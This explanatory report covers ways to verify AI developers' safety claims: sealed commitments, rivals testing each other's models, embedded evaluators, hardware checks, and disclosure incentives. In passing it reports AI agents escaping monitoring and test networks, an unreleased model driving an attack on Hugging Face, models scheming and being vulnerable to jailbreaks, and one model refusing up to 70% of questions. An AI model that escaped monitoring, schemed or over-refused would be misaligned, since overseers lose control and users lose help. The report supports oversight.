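| 50% | 54% | 80% | 41% |
| 60% | 64% | 86% | 11% |

At 60%, even a poor check is enough. A company with five rivals needs to be about 92% sure of each, so it would need a check that exposes about 85% of false declarations.

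This check can also wrongly flag true declarations. If it flags 10% of them, about one in five of the developers it flags is in fact cautious. That's a good reason to let developers reply before anyone publishes an accusation.

These percentages are only illustrations. Nobody has measured how many careless AI developers would make a false declaration, or how many of those declarations any existing check would expose.

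### Sealed records

The least intrusive check is a cryptographic commitment, which lets a developer fix a statement now and reveal it later. For example, the developer writes down its plan for a training run, adds a long random string, runs both through a hash function and publishes the result. A year later it publishes the plan and the random string, so anyone can check that the plan hasn't changed.

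The random string prevents guessing. If the record contained only a start date in 2027, a rival could hash all 365 possible dates in a fraction of a second and see which one matched.

Scientists once used a cruder version. In 1676, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an alphabetical list of the letters in a Latin sentence. He revealed the sentence two years later, which showed that he had already known the law in 1676.

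Cryptographic commitments are a mature technique, and a developer could start using them now at almost no cost. But a commitment only proves that a record hasn't changed since the developer sealed it, not that the record was true. A developer could also seal three different plans and later open only the one that makes it look best. To prevent this, the recipients should agree in advance on how many records there will be and when the developer must open them.

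### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI called the exercise the first joint evaluation of its kind. Both companies switched off some of their models' external safeguards because these would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models in four areas, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* summarises what it found:

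- The models were generally good at respecting the order of priority among instructions, for example when a user contradicts the developer.
- They did less well at resisting jailbreaks.
- They seemed to know when they were unsure and tended not to make false statements, though in one test they managed this by refusing up to 70% of the questions.
- On scheming, or covertly working against instructions, they did especially well in some tests and especially badly in others.

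Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight. It judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially their responses to harmful requests. Both companies' models were too eager to please users.

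Anthropic's praise for o3 is probably the most credible finding of the exercise, since a company gains nothing by saying that a competitor's model is at least as well behaved as its own. Criticism of a rival deserves more suspicion, and so would a series of favorable reports if two companies tested each other every year. A third party could repeat a sample of the tests to check for both kinds of bias.

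Cross-testing works well for claims about how a released model behaves, because the tester doesn't need to see code or training data. It can't check claims about training or about models that a developer uses only internally, so it would have missed the unreleased OpenAI model that drove the attack on Hugging Face. It also lags behind product releases. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, and the tests covered neither.

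The arrangement also depends on goodwill between competitors. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety testing, though it was not obliged to.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine what cross-testing leaves out. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

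OpenAI had already tried something similar that summer, when METR and Redwood Research reviewed its monitoring system. They found several ways for agents to escape monitoring or get around restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA, the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

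OpenAI announced the first phase of its new programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with four research organisations. The tasks in the table below come mainly from ITPro's description of the announcement in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the limits come mainly from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

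| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
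| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, or about 500 working days if they work full time, compared with 18 for the three investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack. Apollo will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

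The assessors still have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee would have to be quite brave to tell Apollo that they think a test result is misleading.

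OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Two other fired safety employees have voiced similar worries. All three may be angry with the company, but the published terms support their main point.

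Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily and the partners are credible, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord of 29 September and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord's promise of independent assessments is much easier to meet.

Developers have a legitimate reason for some of these limits. An assessor who spends four months inside OpenAI could take what they learn to a competitor, and OpenAI's protocols address this risk with conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. But if the assessor is already reading source code, letting them talk to any employee would probably add little to that risk.

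Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right METR and Redwood lacked in the summer. A finding of no subversion means little unless readers know where the assessors were allowed to look.

Using several teams could also help estimate how many flaws evaluators miss, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all flaws. That would put the total at about 20, of which the two teams together have found 16. The true number is probably higher, because all teams tend to miss well-hidden flaws. OpenAI has given its four assessors largely different tasks, so their first reports may not overlap enough for this calculation.

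### Hardware that reports its own use

Chips and sensors could eventually confirm a declaration about a training run without showing an inspector the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. Three of them use equipment:

- Security features in the chips log what the chips computed, for confidential analysis.
- Devices on the network intercept the data that chips exchange and look for differences from the declared use.
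- Sensors measure something physical, such as power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. A separate, secure computer repeats parts of that work.

An inspector can check a run without repeating all of it. For example, a developer could divide a run into 10,000 segments and seal a fingerprint of the model at the end of each. After the fingerprints are sealed, the inspector would choose 200 segments at random and recompute them. If the developer had faked 100 segments, the inspector would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of picking at least one fake. Even this 2% sample would take a lot of computing power. For the 90-day run on 71,000 chips in the earlier example, it would occupy about 1,400 chips for the same 90 days.

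Two chips can get slightly different results from the same calculation if they add the numbers in a different order. The inspector therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a developer that is cheating can try to keep false results within that margin.

None of this equipment is ready to rely on. According to Baker and colleagues, chip features would leave the smallest margin of error but have severe security problems, such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust. Operators might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Network devices and sensors could be added to existing chips, although the strongest network devices need redesigned hardware.

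The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies, all of which rely on people. The first two are relatively simple and could start now. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. A secret training run at a frontier developer would probably involve dozens of engineers, which improves the chance that someone would reveal it. But interviews are much less useful if the developer lets assessors speak only to approved staff.

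All this is meant for governments that check each other, but a developer could still offer one of its clusters for a trial. Baker and colleagues list voluntary commitments by companies as one way to start pilot programmes.

### The planned standards body

Each of these checks would be more useful if every developer accepted it on the same terms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set common terms through their planned standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

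SAFA is still a plan, and the companies' own statements describe only talks and proposals. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports a hoped-for launch by early 2027, citing unnamed people.

The idea is older than the September debate. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a proposal for a US-backed body in July. The three companies were already in talks before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. 李 relays that the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first.

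One of SAFA's planned functions is to define what a developer must do to fulfil the safety commitments it has already made. A written definition of "employee-like access", for example, would provide a standard for judging whether OpenAI's programme offers it.

The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members think lacks the resources. Critics fear that the founders will use the standards to keep out competitors, especially developers of open models. Someone who had worked on matters involving the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was more sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

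Independence may also be a problem. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes knows the subject as well as almost anyone, but METR is assessing OpenAI, which helped found the body she would advise. She would have to stay out of its decisions about METR's work.

### The record on promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of whether AI companies do what they promise. It covers all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, the first seven and the nine that joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the text of the eight commitments. They judged each company only on what it had published itself by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and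 outside analysis.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, the equivalent of 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, or four. The six FMF members took the first six places, each with at least 60%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, earning about 8 of a possible 48 points, and 11 companies scored nothing. Some hardly develop models of their own, so the commitment never suited them well. Others may have excellent security that they don't want to describe.

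The scores in this study measure how well the companies documented their conduct. A company could have kept a commitment and still scored zero because the researchers found too little public evidence of it. The companies had never promised to publish such evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting.

This matters most for information sharing, which has four indicators. Two cover whether the company shares information with other companies and with governments. The other two cover whether it has a forum or mechanism for sharing, and whether that forum deals with risks. A company can show that it belongs to a forum by pointing to a press release, but the warnings are confidential. A company that sent one warning would also get the same yes-or-no score as a company that sent a hundred. The study's evidence stops in December 2024, so it doesn't cover the FMF's agreement of March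 2025.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and publicly verifiable. They suggest, for example, that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it.

Even a precise promise can be hard for outsiders to check. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very powerful AI. Only people inside the company could see whether it was doing so. *Fortune* reported the following May that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

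The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled mainly by university researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers changed some of the questions and the set of companies between those editions, which may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while the index's Frontier Model Forum members scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little benefit in a high one.

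Some of the promises made in autumn 2026 will be easier for outsiders to test than others. Besides early warnings, signatories of the Paris call promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong, but BetaKit notes that nobody has explained how these promises will be enforced. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that signatories of the White House Accord agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor, but that won't show whether the auditor can examine anything important, which is a particular concern because the company picks and pays it.

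### When silence reads as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies may voluntarily disclose almost everything because customers treat silence as a bad sign. If this held for AI developers, most of the checking discussed here would be unnecessary.

Suppose the agents of five developers escaped from test networks 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 times last year, and each developer can easily prove its number. Outsiders know the five numbers but not which developer has which, so they assume that a silent developer had the average, which is 2. The developers with 0 and 1 look better if they publish, so they do. The average among the remaining three is now 3, so the developer with 2 publishes as well. That raises the average to 3.5, and the developer with 3 publishes. Outsiders can then infer that the last developer had 4 escapes, even if it stays silent.

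Even in ordinary markets, buyers don't always treat missing information as a warning. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, nearly all low-fat salad dressings carried them, while many fattier ones did not. The economist Alan Mathios found that the fattiest dressings lost sales once labels were required, so many shoppers had evidently not taken a missing label as a sign of high fat content.

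For AI incidents the argument has a deeper problem, because outsiders don't know whether a silent developer has anything to disclose. Suppose that 20% of developers have had a serious escape that nobody else knows about, and that the other 80% can't prove they haven't. If all of them stay silent, an outsider can conclude only that each one has a 20% chance of having had an escape. A developer that discloses its escape raises that to 100%, so it has a strong reason to stay silent.

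Outside audits can restore the pressure to disclose. If auditors could reliably certify that a developer had no escapes, and half of the developers with clean records were certified, the chance that an uncertified developer was hiding an escape would rise to 33%. If 95% of the developers with clean records were certified, the chance would be 83%, and staying silent would be nearly as bad for a developer as admitting an escape.

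The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. Until OpenAI's admission in July, outsiders had little reason to ask whether a developer's test agents had broken into other companies. Afterwards they had reason to ask every developer, and Anthropic and Meta soon came forward. But Google stayed silent until a newspaper asked, so the pressure was not enough to make every developer come forward unprompted.

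Developers can also publish accurate results selectively. Suppose an unsafe model has a 60% chance of passing a noisy safety test, and a developer runs the test five times. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The developer can then publish a passing result and leave out the others. A sealed list of the planned tests, with an agreed date for opening it, would let readers see how many results are missing.

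### How to judge a scheme

A few signs help distinguish a disclosure scheme that deserves trust from one that mainly improves its members' image:

- A careless company would find it hard to take part. If it could sign without changing anything, the signature tells others very little.
- Published results include totals: how many tests a developer ran, how many records it searched and how many incidents it found, as well as the ones it describes.
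- Members file a report every quarter even if nothing happened. A developer that has to write "no incidents" can't hide behind silence, and a materially false answer about catastrophic risk could bring a penalty under the state laws.
- Evaluators choose whom to interview, and can say publicly what the developer refused to show them.
- Someone other than the developer confirms that it has fixed the problems they found.
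- Promises come with a date and name the evidence that would show the developer had kept them.
- The developer can't end the arrangement, or decline to renew it, just because it dislikes a report.
- The scheme has produced some bad news about its own members. If two years of inspections at several frontier developers turn up nothing embarrassing, the inspectors probably aren't seeing enough.
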